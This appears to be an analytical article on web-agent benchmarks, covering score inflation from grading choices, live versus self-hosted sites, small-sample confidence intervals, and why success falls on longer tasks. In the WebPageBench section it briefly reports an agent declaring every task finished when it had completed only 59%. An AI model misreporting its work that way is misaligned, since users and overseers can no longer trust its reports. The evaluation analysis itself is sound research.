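### Scores in 2026

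Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen much higher since then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for that model using only screenshots, and 70.9% for the agent in the company's Atlas browser. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes a result of 84% from a customer, whom eCommerceNews identifies as a tech lead at Browserbase. Müller reports the highest score, 97%, for Browser Use's own agent on all 300 tasks.

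The program around the model also affects the score. Princeton's results page for *SeeAct*, an agent from early 2024, lists only 42.33% with GPT-5.

The rise from 61% to more than 90% is far larger than WebJudge's average error, so switching to a similarly accurate judge wouldn't explain it. The order of the top agents is less certain, because a four-point difference is too small to rank two agents scored by different judges. Browser Use scored its agent with its own judge, which it had aligned with human verdicts, and Müller notes that OpenAI published neither its judge nor its results for individual tasks. When agents succeed on more than 90% of tasks, even a judge that passed everything would agree with people more than 90% of the time, so an agreement rate is little evidence of whether a judge can spot the remaining failures.

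The benchmark may now be too easy to distinguish between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gave no success rate for it and reported only that the new model and an updated program completed "Mind2Web" tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous set-up.

### One benchmark, several tests

WebVoyager shows how much scores can depend on the tester's decisions before and after a run. Akkil and colleagues compared how developers had produced their published WebVoyager results.

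| Agent | Tasks used | Graded by | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | All 643 | People | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic grader | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic grader, with people rechecking failures | 89% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | People, three per task | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Unknown | 87% |

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. The developers also rechecked runs marked as failed or unknown but not those marked as successful, which pushes the score up in the same way as the WebArena-Lite review. Skyvern's developers changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe to ask for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

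*Emergence WebVoyager* attempts to fix these choices in advance. Each of its 535 tasks names the website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script sets travel dates relative to the day of the test, such as a hotel stay from 20 to 24 days later. This keeps the tasks from expiring and keeps their difficulty constant, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach the date. Akkil and colleagues also changed "book" to "find" where the user only wanted a suitable hotel, and replaced "open now" with a fixed time.

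The rules for running and scoring are fixed too. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and a tester may repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure. Two people then grade each run using written criteria for that task, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

Under these conditions, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, 18.4 points below the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its success ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. Exaggeration by OpenAI can't account for the whole gap, because Akkil and colleagues also made the test harder by replacing easy questions and stopping agents from switching sites. OpenAI hadn't disclosed which tasks it removed or how it graded the rest, so outsiders can't determine how much of the gap came from scoring. Akkil and colleagues also work at Emergence AI, which develops Agent-E, a competitor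 to Operator. Still, the result shows that other developers couldn't safely compare their own scores with OpenAI's 87%.

### Self-hosted and live sites

Testers can restore a self-hosted site and query its database, so they can repeat a test and check the final state. Outsiders can't inspect a live shop's order records, so they need a person or an LLM to judge whether the task was done, or they need rules based on page addresses, and those rules stop working when the site changes.

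The same actions on a live site can also lead to different results. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of training tasks on live sites, gives the example of a shop whose front page shows different products on each visit. Sites also vary by the visitor's location. A sports site may leave ice hockey off its front page in some countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to deal with a cookie notice first. Akkil and colleagues recommend running all tests from the United States, but many published results don't include the agent's location.

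Live sites have features that self-hosted copies often lack, such as pop-ups, endlessly scrolling lists and elaborate date pickers. An agent that has never encountered these may do well on a copy and fail on the real site. Live benchmarks are not necessarily harder, though. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the self-hosted WebArena. The tasks, graders and page formats also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sites.

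Tasks on live websites need constant maintenance. More than 75 of the original WebVoyager tasks contained fixed dates that have passed or will pass. Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty, but scores from different months may then come from slightly different tests.

Testers also differ in how they score blocked access. Some count a CAPTCHA as a failure, and others don't report what they did. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection, so their results don't cover those sites. Even on the remaining sites, the score may depend partly on whether the site recognizes the agent as a bot. Müller says Browser Use's additions include a browser that is hard to detect, and attributes the agent's few remaining failures to unavailable or changed sites and ambiguous instructions.

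Self-hosting doesn't guarantee a clean test either. Gan and colleagues reset their sites before each evaluation, yet at least one task showed signs of changes left over from the previous run.

### What a failed run leaves unknown

A success rate doesn't distinguish wrong results from unfinished tasks, although buying the wrong laptop costs the user money and leaving the order unfinished doesn't. When Browser Use tested Claude Fable 5 on 100 tasks of its own, 80 passed, the judge marked 16 as incorrect, and 4 reached the 30-minute time limit. More time might have helped with those four, but not with wrong answers the agent had already submitted.

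In Gan and colleagues' best set-up, 102 runs still counted as failures, for many different reasons. In 32, the main problem was that the agent kept scrolling up and down without learning anything new. In 13 it answered too early, in 9 it issued a command that the browser couldn't execute, and in 8 it left a form or edit incomplete. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

Two runs show how little the final verdict reveals. In one, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by the fourth step, but then repeatedly used the wrong format to finish, and the program recorded an error. In the other, the agent had to produce a sales report for February. It opened the right form and entered the right dates but never ran the report.

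## The same actions tested alone and inside a task

Scores for single actions and scores for whole tasks usually come from different benchmarks, which also differ in their pages, agents and graders, so when the scores disagree, it is hard to say why. With WebSuite, Li and Waldo tried to remove some of those differences by testing the same agents on the same kinds of page component, such as links, menus and forms, both alone and inside a working online shop. The experiment is small, and its agents date from 2022 and early 2024, so its results don't show how well current models perform. It is still useful because it lets us compare an agent's success rate on a single action with its rate on the same action during a task.

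### How WebSuite traces a failure to an action

Li and Waldo sort web actions into three groups. Operational actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a field, use a component directly. Navigational actions take the agent to another part of the site, for instance through a menu. Informational actions, such as finding the right product, concern the site's content. One navigational action can require several operational ones.

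The components keep a log. When the agent uses a link or a field, the component adds an entry, and in a single-action test the grader can check for the expected one. In the shop, Li and Waldo combine the log with two other sources of evidence, which lets them trace a failed order in three steps:

1. A verifier checks the final page to decide whether the order succeeded.
2. The page addresses, which contain the search terms and the cart, show the last checkpoint the agent passed.
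3. Each checkpoint has a "golden log", a list of the entries that a correct run would produce on the way to it. An entry that is missing from the agent's log identifies the action that went wrong.

Suppose an agent ordering a laptop stops on the search results page. The page's address shows that the agent searched for the right thing. The golden log for the next checkpoint contains a click on the laptop's link, and the agent's log doesn't, so the agent failed at clicking the link.

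This works best when there are few ways to get from one checkpoint to the next, because a golden log, like a Mind2Web recording, covers only one route. If the agent reached the laptop through a category menu and the order failed later, comparing its actions with a log written for the search route could identify the wrong action as the cause.

### Time limits and the automatic stop

Li and Waldo allow 90 or 300 seconds for a single-action test, depending on the test, and 300 seconds for a shopping task. Their program also ends a shopping run as soon as the agent reaches the final page. Agents often failed to stop after finishing, so Li and Waldo added this rule to measure only whether an agent could do the task.

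The explanation for natbot, the older of their two agents, is that the model has no way to report that it has finished. Natbot's original prompt offers the model five commands, none of which ends the run: scroll up, scroll down, click, type, and type followed by Enter.

The automatic stop inflates the scores because the run ends at the first confirmation page and counts as a success. Without the stop, an agent that had ordered correctly might return to the shop and order a second laptop.

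The newer *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether an agent completes a task and whether it declares itself finished. Its six mock sites log events such as adding an item to the basket, and a task succeeds if the log contains every required event, whatever the agent reports. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the agent program OpenHands, met all the requirements in 87 of 152 tasks (57.2%), but in 18 of those it never declared itself finished. Requiring both would have lowered the success rate to 45.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in OpenManus, declared all 152 tasks finished, but it had met all the requirements in only 59% of them.

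### Two agents and one order

Friedman's *natbot* is a small program that lets people "drive a browser with GPT-3", according to its project page. It opens a browser and gives the model a text representation of the page (Willison, 2022) but no images.

SeeAct, from *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, also gives GPT-4V a screenshot of the page, and GPT-4V describes the next action in words. In the version that worked best, it then chooses the target as MindAct does, by answering multiple-choice questions about a shortlist of HTML elements.

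Li and Waldo ran each task eight times. The table shows how far the agents got with an order.

| Checkpoint | natbot | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Search made | 8 of 8 | Some runs |
| Item opened | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Laptop in cart | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Shipping filled in | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

natbot searched, opened the item and put it in the cart in every run, but got past the shipping form only once. Its conditional pass rate is therefore 100% for opening the item and for the cart, and 12.5% for shipping.

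SeeAct reached the search results but never opened an item, so its scores of zero on the cart and the shipping form are not evidence that natbot was better at either.

The agents look about equally bad on task success alone, since natbot completed at most one order in eight and SeeAct completed none. But natbot has a much higher checkpoint completion rate, having reached 25 of 32 checkpoints (78%) while SeeAct reached at most 8 (25%). The agents also need different repairs, because one fails at a link and the other at a form.

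### What eight runs can establish

The usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate $\hat{p}$ measured over $n$ runs is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

If the agent passes every run or none, the margin is zero, and Li and Waldo's appendix gives rates of 0% with a margin of "±0". Taken literally, a margin of zero after eight failures would mean that the agent can never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 test items, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did worse. For small tests they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

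$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Another option is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. With eight runs, the three methods give these results:

| Runs passed | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 32% | 0% to 37% |
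| 1 of 8 | −10% to 35% | 2% to 47% | 0.3% to 53% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% | 63% to 100% |

For one pass in eight, the usual formula gives an interval that extends below zero. The choice between exact and Wilson intervals matters much less. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact intervals contain the true rate more often than intended, so they are wider than necessary. Wilson intervals usually come within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95% coverage, but their coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Natbot's perfect scores come from a similarly extreme situation, so the exact interval is safer for them.

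The Wilson interval for SeeAct's success rate at opening the item extends to almost a third. For natbot getting past the shipping form, the interval runs from near zero to nearly half. natbot succeeded with the cart in all 8 runs, but the interval still includes a failure rate of about one in three. An agent would have to fail 73 times in a row before the upper end of the interval for its success rate fell to 5%.

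Eight runs are enough to detect a very large drop, however. natbot passed the cart checkpoint in all eight runs and the shipping checkpoint in one. If the two checkpoints were equally hard and the nine passes had fallen at random among the 16 attempts, eight of them would have landed on the cart only about once in 1,400 times. So the shipping form was harder for natbot than the cart. Eight runs are too few to show precisely how much harder, or to reliably separate two agents whose true pass rates were 50% and 70%.

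These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same task. Li and Waldo used two shopping tasks on one plain site, so another hundred runs would have narrowed the intervals without showing how natbot would handle a different shop's form.

### Single-test rates against rates in the task

Two of Li and Waldo's comparisons test whether an agent's score on a single action is a ceiling on how well it performs that action inside a task. If it is, an agent that clicks a link correctly 90% of the time on an almost empty page should do no better on a busy shopping site.

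| Agent and action | Alone | In shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, clicking a link | 37.5% | 0% (0 of 13) |
| natbot, filling in a basic form | 25% | 100% |

SeeAct's results are consistent with the ceiling. Its 37.5% success rate when clicking the link alone is three successes in eight runs, and it failed all 13 attempts in the shop. If the setting made no difference, all three successes would fall in the single tests by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that links were harder for SeeAct in the shop. The evidence would be stronger if the 13 failures were independent, but they all happened on the same site and may have a single cause.

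natbot's results break the ceiling. A developer who had relied on the single test would have predicted that natbot could fill in the form in at most a quarter of tasks, yet its measured rate in tasks was 100%. How surprising this is depends on the number of attempts. An agent with a true rate of 25% would pass eight attempts out of eight about once in 65,000 times, but it would pass a single attempt one time in four. The 100% also sits awkwardly beside the shipping checkpoint, which natbot passed in only one run. It is certainly not evidence that natbot could handle a checkout.

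Still, an action might go better inside a task, where the form may have clearer labels or fewer fields. The task also gives the agent a goal and details to enter, which could make an ambiguous field easier to interpret. Forms in the same taxonomy category can differ in difficulty, so a single-action score is not a reliable upper or lower limit on how often the agent will succeed at that kind of action in a task.

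Li and Waldo's paper is inconsistent about both links and menus. The main text describes SeeAct as strong at clicking links in isolation, but the appendix gives its success rate as 37.5%. If the main text is right, the gap between single tests and tasks is even larger than the table suggests, so the direction of the finding is the same either way. The success rates for menus also differ between two of the paper's tables. Because there is no way to tell which figures are right, the menu results can't support a comparison between the settings.

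### A click on the box around the link

The log recorded that SeeAct had failed to click the link, but not what it had done instead. It might have chosen another product, scrolled past the right one or clicked on empty space. Li and Waldo had to watch the runs to discover that SeeAct was selecting the container around the link rather than the link itself.

The mistake makes sense because SeeAct chooses elements from a multiple-choice list, where a link and the HTML element containing it can look very similar. A product's link may share a container with its picture and price, and the container's text includes the link's text. A click on the words inside the link opens it, but a click on the container does nothing if it lands beside the link.

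SeeAct's developers had already identified grounding as its main weakness. In their tests on 90 live tasks, SeeAct completed 37.8% when it chose elements from the list and 51.1% when people selected the elements that GPT-4V had described. They also warned that text alone sometimes can't distinguish similar elements. In Li and Waldo's shop, SeeAct may have identified the right laptop but failed to select the right element to open it. A developer might be able to fix the problem by leaving unclickable containers out of the list, without changing the model.

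The score of 0 out of 13 is a poor estimate of how well SeeAct clicked links in general, because an agent that could never click links would not have completed more than a third of tasks on live websites. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard also lists a later version of SeeAct, based on GPT-4o, as completing 60.2% of that benchmark's easy tasks. The most likely explanation for the zero is that Li and Waldo's shop had a page structure that SeeAct handled especially badly, which makes their result useful as a bug report.

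Both agents are now outdated. SeeAct remained a respectable baseline for about a year, and in 2025 Xue, Qi and colleagues were surprised that many newer agents did no better. But even with GPT-5 as its model, SeeAct scores far below the best agents of 2026 on Online-Mind2Web.

### Components in crowded surroundings

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-action half of WebSuite on a much larger scale in *ComponentBench*. They wrote 2,910 short tasks covering 97 kinds of component, including date pickers, sliders and data tables, and built the pages with component libraries that many real sites use. A person needed 2.7 steps per task on average, slightly more than a single click. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the one for invoices and press that table's "Apply" button. The agent fails if it selects the right filters but doesn't apply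 them.

A model's score on these tasks can vary widely depending on how it receives the page. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of them when it got the accessibility tree and a screenshot, but 48.9% when it got only the screenshot and had to give coordinates. A developer comparing a component score with a task score therefore has to use the same page format for both.

The surroundings matter as well. Guan and colleagues varied the number of other items on the page while still testing one component. Moderate clutter lowered the average pass rate by 14.3 percentage points for agents that worked from screenshots alone, but by only 0.2 points for agents that also had the accessibility tree. For GPT-5.4, the clutter reversed the order of the two formats:

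| GPT-5.4 receives | No clutter | Moderate clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 86.1% | 72.6% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 81.6% | 82.3% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.4 on bare pages would choose screenshots alone, which would probably be the wrong choice for a crowded shopping site. The benchmark has thousands of tasks and tests recent models, so it provides much better evidence than WebSuite that an action can be harder on a realistic page than on an empty one. When Guan and colleagues repeated runs on 278 of the tasks, overall pass rates changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

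They also tried to find the causes of failure without watching every run. A program sorted 8,864 failed runs from five models into categories, and a language model labelled the 2,752 failures of one model. The program attributed 11.2% of failures to choosing the wrong target, the category that would include SeeAct's container clicks, while the language model attributed 31.6% to it. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two methods covered different sets of runs and used different categories, but a gap this wide is a reason to check a sample of runs by hand before deciding what to fix.

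Guan and colleagues did not test whether an agent's component scores predict its success on long tasks, and leave that to future work. WebPageBench, built by Emelyanov and colleagues, could help because they can replace one component in a task without changing the instruction or the success conditions. For example, an agent may have to book the same train ticket with a pop-up calendar in one version and a typed date in another. The difference in success rates would show how much the component matters inside the task, although a new component can also change the layout and the number of actions needed. Emelyanov and colleagues made 87 such variants from 25 tasks, but the results published so far combine the variants with the originals, so the effect of each replacement is still unknown.

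Emelyanov and colleagues' breakdown by component type also relies on small samples. The best combination of model and agent program passed all four tasks that mainly tested date pickers and two of the four that mainly tested payment forms. The Wilson intervals are 51% to 100% for dates and 15% to 85% for payments. They advise against ranking agents on categories this small.

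## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that gets 95% of browser actions right would do well in most single-action tests. But the laptop order takes about ten steps, and one wrong step can spoil it, so the same agent would complete only about 60% of orders. Success falls as tasks get longer even when every step is equally hard. A low score on long tasks is therefore evidence of some further weakness only if it is lower than this effect alone would produce.

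### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It gets the first step right with probability $p$, the first two with probability $p \times p$, and all $n$ with probability

$$P(\text{task success}) = p^n.$$

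| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

The difference between 95% and 99% looks small in a single-action test, but over 50 steps it separates an agent that completes 8% of tasks from one that completes 61%. The formula also gives the length at which an agent succeeds half the time:

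$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up on a grounding benchmark, but it could determine whether an agent is usable for an afternoon's work.

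Real results don't follow the formula exactly. Mind2Web nearly meets its conditions, because each step starts from the recording, whatever the agent did before. The best step success rate there was 52.0%. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average Mind2Web task has 7.7 steps. The formula therefore predicts that the agent will get every step right in $0.52^{7.7}$, or 0.65%, of tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, eight times as high.

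### When the assumptions fail

That gap most likely arises because tasks differ in difficulty and length, which makes the true success rate higher than one calculated from averages. Imagine a benchmark of 20-step tasks split evenly between two websites. An agent gets every step right on one site and 90% of steps right on the other. Its average step accuracy is 95%, so the formula predicts 36% task success. But it completes every task on the first site and 12% of those on the second, or 56% overall. Variation in length has the same effect, since an agent with a mediocre step score can still complete a two-step task.

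Differences in difficulty between the steps of one task, by contrast, lower the completion rate. If nine steps out of ten always succeed and the tenth succeeds half the time, the average success rate per step is 95%, but the agent completes the task in only 50% of runs. If every step succeeded 95% of the time, it would complete about 60%. One difficult form is enough to cause this drop, as natbot's attempts at the shipping page showed.

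Recovery raises success. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + r(1-p).$$

An agent with $p = 0.95$ that repairs half its mistakes has $p' = 0.975$, which raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 60%. But repairs take extra steps, and some mistakes are permanent, such as paying for the wrong laptop.

Errors that cause later errors are harder to account for, because whether the formula overestimates or underestimates success depends on where the tester got $p$. If $p$ comes from single-action tests, and the clutter an agent creates during a real run makes its later actions less accurate, the formula will overestimate success. For example, an agent that scores 98% in isolated tests should complete 67% of 20-step tasks. If its accuracy drops to 94% for the last ten steps, it completes 44%.

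The opposite happens if the tester measures $p$ as the share of correct steps across whole runs. Errors clustered in a few runs lower the task success rate less than the same number of scattered errors. Suppose 10% of all steps in a set of ten-step runs are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about 35% of runs contain none. If one early mistake sends a run off course, the errors may all fall in the same tenth of the runs, and the other 90% succeed.

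Some evidence suggests that a long history makes agents worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites an experiment in which web agents completed 40–50% of tasks in a short version. Their success rate fell below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interaction, even though the model's input still contained the relevant information. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. The review also concludes that failure compounds non-linearly with length, but that alone would not show that steps affect one another, because the success rate for independent steps, $p^n$, is also non-linear.

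### Joining tasks that agents can already do

Furuta and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by joining MiniWoB exercises. Their benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 tasks, each made of two to eight exercises with instructions connected by "and then". In one task the agent has to tick some checkboxes, enter a password and close a dialog box, and it succeeds only if it does all three. Five of the tasks lead from one page to another, for example from a login form to an email program.

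Earlier agents had completed most of the exercises at least 80% of the time on average, so a failure was more likely to come from combining them than from any single exercise. Furuta and colleagues ran every joined task 100 times. They tested prompted agents, which are general models given instructions and a few worked examples, and fine-tuned agents, which are smaller models given extra training on MiniWoB recordings. Both kinds had seen examples only of single exercises.

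| Agents | Single exercises | Joined tasks | Joined tasks, instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

Multiplying the success rates of single exercises can't explain the prompted agents' fall. At 94% per exercise, they should complete 88% of tasks that join two exercises and 83% of those that join three. Even if every task had joined eight exercises, they should have completed 61%. Joining the exercises therefore lowered success by more than the extra steps alone would. The fine-tuned agents came much closer to their predicted rates, which at 85.4% per exercise are 73% for two exercises and 62% for three.

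The prompted agents' two averages are not quite comparable, because the 94.0% includes results with GPT-4 while the 24.9% is for GPT-3.5 alone. But RCI, an agent that has the model criticize and revise its own plan, fell almost as steeply with GPT-3.5 alone, from 90.6% to 28.7%. With GPT-4 it completed 56.0% of the joined tasks, so a better model avoided much of the drop. Both models are now several generations old, and the size of the effect may be very different today.

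When the average task doubled from 3.6 to 7.2 steps, the average instruction became more than four times as long. Prompted agents often left out intermediate actions. One agent, which had to enter a password in two fields, select an option and submit the form, planned to type the password twice but left out the clicks needed to put the cursor in the fields. An agent that had learned from examples of short instructions might well make such mistakes even if it were no worse at clicking.

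The reversed instructions are the clearest sign that the wording mattered. One might read "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The correct actions and their order are the same as before, so the formula predicts no change. But success rates fell by another 6.9 percentage points for the prompted agents and 23.8 for the fine-tuned ones. In one failed run, the agent followed the order of the words, selecting the option before entering the password. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the examples, which all ran from first action to last, had taught agents to read instructions that way.

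The difficulty of the parts still mattered. For each joined task, Furuta and colleagues multiplied the agents' success rates on its exercises. The product correlated with actual success at 0.691, averaged over five agents, so it accounted for about 48% of the variation between tasks. Success was lower where the instruction was longer (a correlation of −0.579) and where the page's code was more deeply nested (−0.433). The product's correlation with actual success would be the same if every score were 30 points lower, so it is compatible with the large unexplained fall in the average.

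### Short and long office tasks

Benchmarks of business software show equally steep falls. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) cites WorkArena++, a 2024 set of 682 tasks in ServiceNow. GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the simplest tasks, such as filling in a form. It completed 3% of the tasks that combined several operations and came with step-by-step instructions, and none of those that arrived as a ticket and required the agent to consult a knowledge base. People completed 93.9%.

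An agent that starts at 42.7% can fall to almost nothing on longer tasks without a new kind of failure. At that success rate, it would complete four such tasks in a row only 3.3% of the time. OfficeBench, another benchmark from 2024, shows a similar pattern. Success fell from 64.5% on tasks with one application to 21.4% on tasks with three, while an agent with a 64.5% success rate would complete three separate tasks in a row 27% of the time. These comparisons are rough, because a longer task isn't simply a chain of shorter ones.

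UI-CUBE, a benchmark by Cristescu and colleagues, has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date or searching a table, and 90 complex ones. The complex tasks include compiling quarterly sales figures, copying data from a spreadsheet into a form, and filing an expense report in an imitation of the program Concur. A program checks the final state of the application or the agent's submitted answer. The five agents tested completed 67–85% of the simple tasks and 9–19% of the complex ones, while people completed 97.9% and 61.2%, respectively.

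Cristescu and colleagues call this a "capability cliff" and attribute it to fundamental limits in the agents' architecture, particularly in memory, planning and tracking state. They argue mainly from the agents' performance relative to humans, which was 68–87% on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex ones. They reason that this ratio should have stayed the same if the difference between the tasks were merely one of scale.

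The simplest model predicts that an agent's success rate will fall relative to a more accurate person's as tasks get longer, because errors compound with each step. If the agent gets 98% of steps right and the person gets 99% right, the agent's success rate is 95% of the person's over five steps and 60% over fifty, even though neither has become worse at any individual step.

The paper's numbers also allow a more direct test, which Cristescu and colleagues did not run. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for simple tasks and 41.4 for complex ones, so complex tasks were about 7.4 times as long. If an agent's chance of error per step stays constant, its success rate on complex tasks should be its success rate on simple tasks raised to the power 7.4.

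| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks, predicted | Complex tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| People | 97.9% | 85.5% | 61.2% |

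Whether the agents' scores suggest a sudden drop in success depends on screen size. Averaged over three screen sizes, four of the five agents did better on complex tasks than a constant error rate predicts, which suggests no such drop. But the average includes the largest screens (4K), where agents clicked the wrong place so often that their scores on simple tasks fell to between 35% and 69%. Those scores lower the average for simple tasks, and with it the prediction for complex ones. The same calculation gives a different answer for an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screen.

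| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks, predicted | Complex tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 73.5% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 84.6% | 29.0% | 16.4% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 23.9% | 13.4% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 89.0% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 91.2% | 50.6% | 28.4% |

Four of the five agents now fall well short of their predicted success rates. On the smallest screen all five do, and the GPT-5 agent completes 17.9% of complex tasks instead of the predicted 64%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the results at a fixed screen size.

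People also did worse than predicted, which suggests that the individual steps were harder in the complex tasks or that the grading was stricter. A success rate $s$ over $n$ steps implies an error rate per step of $1 - s^{1/n}$. For people, this rate roughly tripled, from 0.4% on simple tasks to 1.2% on complex ones. On the ordinary screen, the GPT-5 agent's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.0%, and none of the other four agents had a larger relative increase. On the smallest screen, the agents' rates grew by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8, similar to the increase for people.

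Agents thus made more mistakes per step than people on both kinds of task, but the change from simple to complex tasks was not clearly worse for them. Cristescu and colleagues say people struggled because they had never used the applications before, some tasks took more than 150 steps, and a single mistake could fail the whole run. People also had to type some answers by hand in JSON, a data format in which a missing comma makes the answer invalid. That part should be easier for a language model, so the same increase in errors may have had different causes in people and agents.

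The calculation is crude in other ways. The human error rate on simple tasks comes from only about 2% of attempts, so a few more or fewer slips would change it considerably. The number of steps a person needs is also only a rough measure of how many things an agent has to get right, since the agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. The complex tasks also varied greatly in length, from an average of 4 steps in one group to 75 in another, but repeating the calculation for each group separately hardly changes the result for the ordinary screen. The predictions become 15%, 28%, 24%, 39% and 46%, in the order of the table, and all five agents still fall short of them.

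None of this rules out the memory problems that Cristescu and colleagues describe. They saw agents lose their place in repetitive work and then repeat some items or skip others. Some agents tried the same failed action over and over, or kept scrolling down to look for something further up the page. But the scores don't show that the architecture causes these problems, or that better training couldn't fix them. Artificial Analysis reports that the best agents of 2026 score 98% on a different set of office tasks in the browser, which is evidence against a fixed limit.

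Cristescu and colleagues recommend dividing complex work into workflows of simple steps that current models can handle. That may be good advice, but it also suits their employer, UiPath, which sells software for automating workflows and built the agent program in three of the five set-ups.

### Tasks that take people hours

In most of these benchmarks, a "long" task takes a person a few minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The newer tasks cover desktop programs as well as websites, but 62 require a browser. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using rules in a PDF, receipts in an email account, charges in a bank account, and an employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should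 contain.

The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the new tasks, compared with 83.5% on a revised version of the original benchmark. Whether this is more or less than compounding errors would predict depends on how task length is measured. When it performed one action at a time, Opus 4.8 took 190.5 steps per task and completed 18.5%. Tasks in the original benchmark took about 30 steps, so the new ones were 6.4 times as long, and a constant error rate per step predicts about 32% success. Measured in human time, the new tasks were 48 times as long, and a constant error rate per minute predicts 0.02%. The agent did somewhat worse than the per-step prediction and far better than the per-minute one.

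The partial scores are another reason not to assume independence. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit on average, with about 27 checkpoints per task. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have passed all of them less than once in ten million attempts. It actually passed all of them in about one task out of five. Success is concentrated in certain tasks and runs, as it was in Mind2Web.

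*OSWorld 2.0* also breaks down completion by the time a person would need. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The zero for the longest tasks is weak evidence of a hard limit, because the benchmark's 108 tasks are split among several time bands and each band is small. Success also fell from easy to hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

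Agents struggled with many short tasks as well as long ones. The XLANG team compared the time people needed for each task with the average partial score of five agents, and called a task hard for agents if that score was below 0.3. By this measure, 76.3% of tasks that took people over two hours were hard for agents, as were 44.4% of those that took under half an hour. Only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for agents. Judging by these percentages, the short group probably contained just nine tasks, so its figures are very uncertain.

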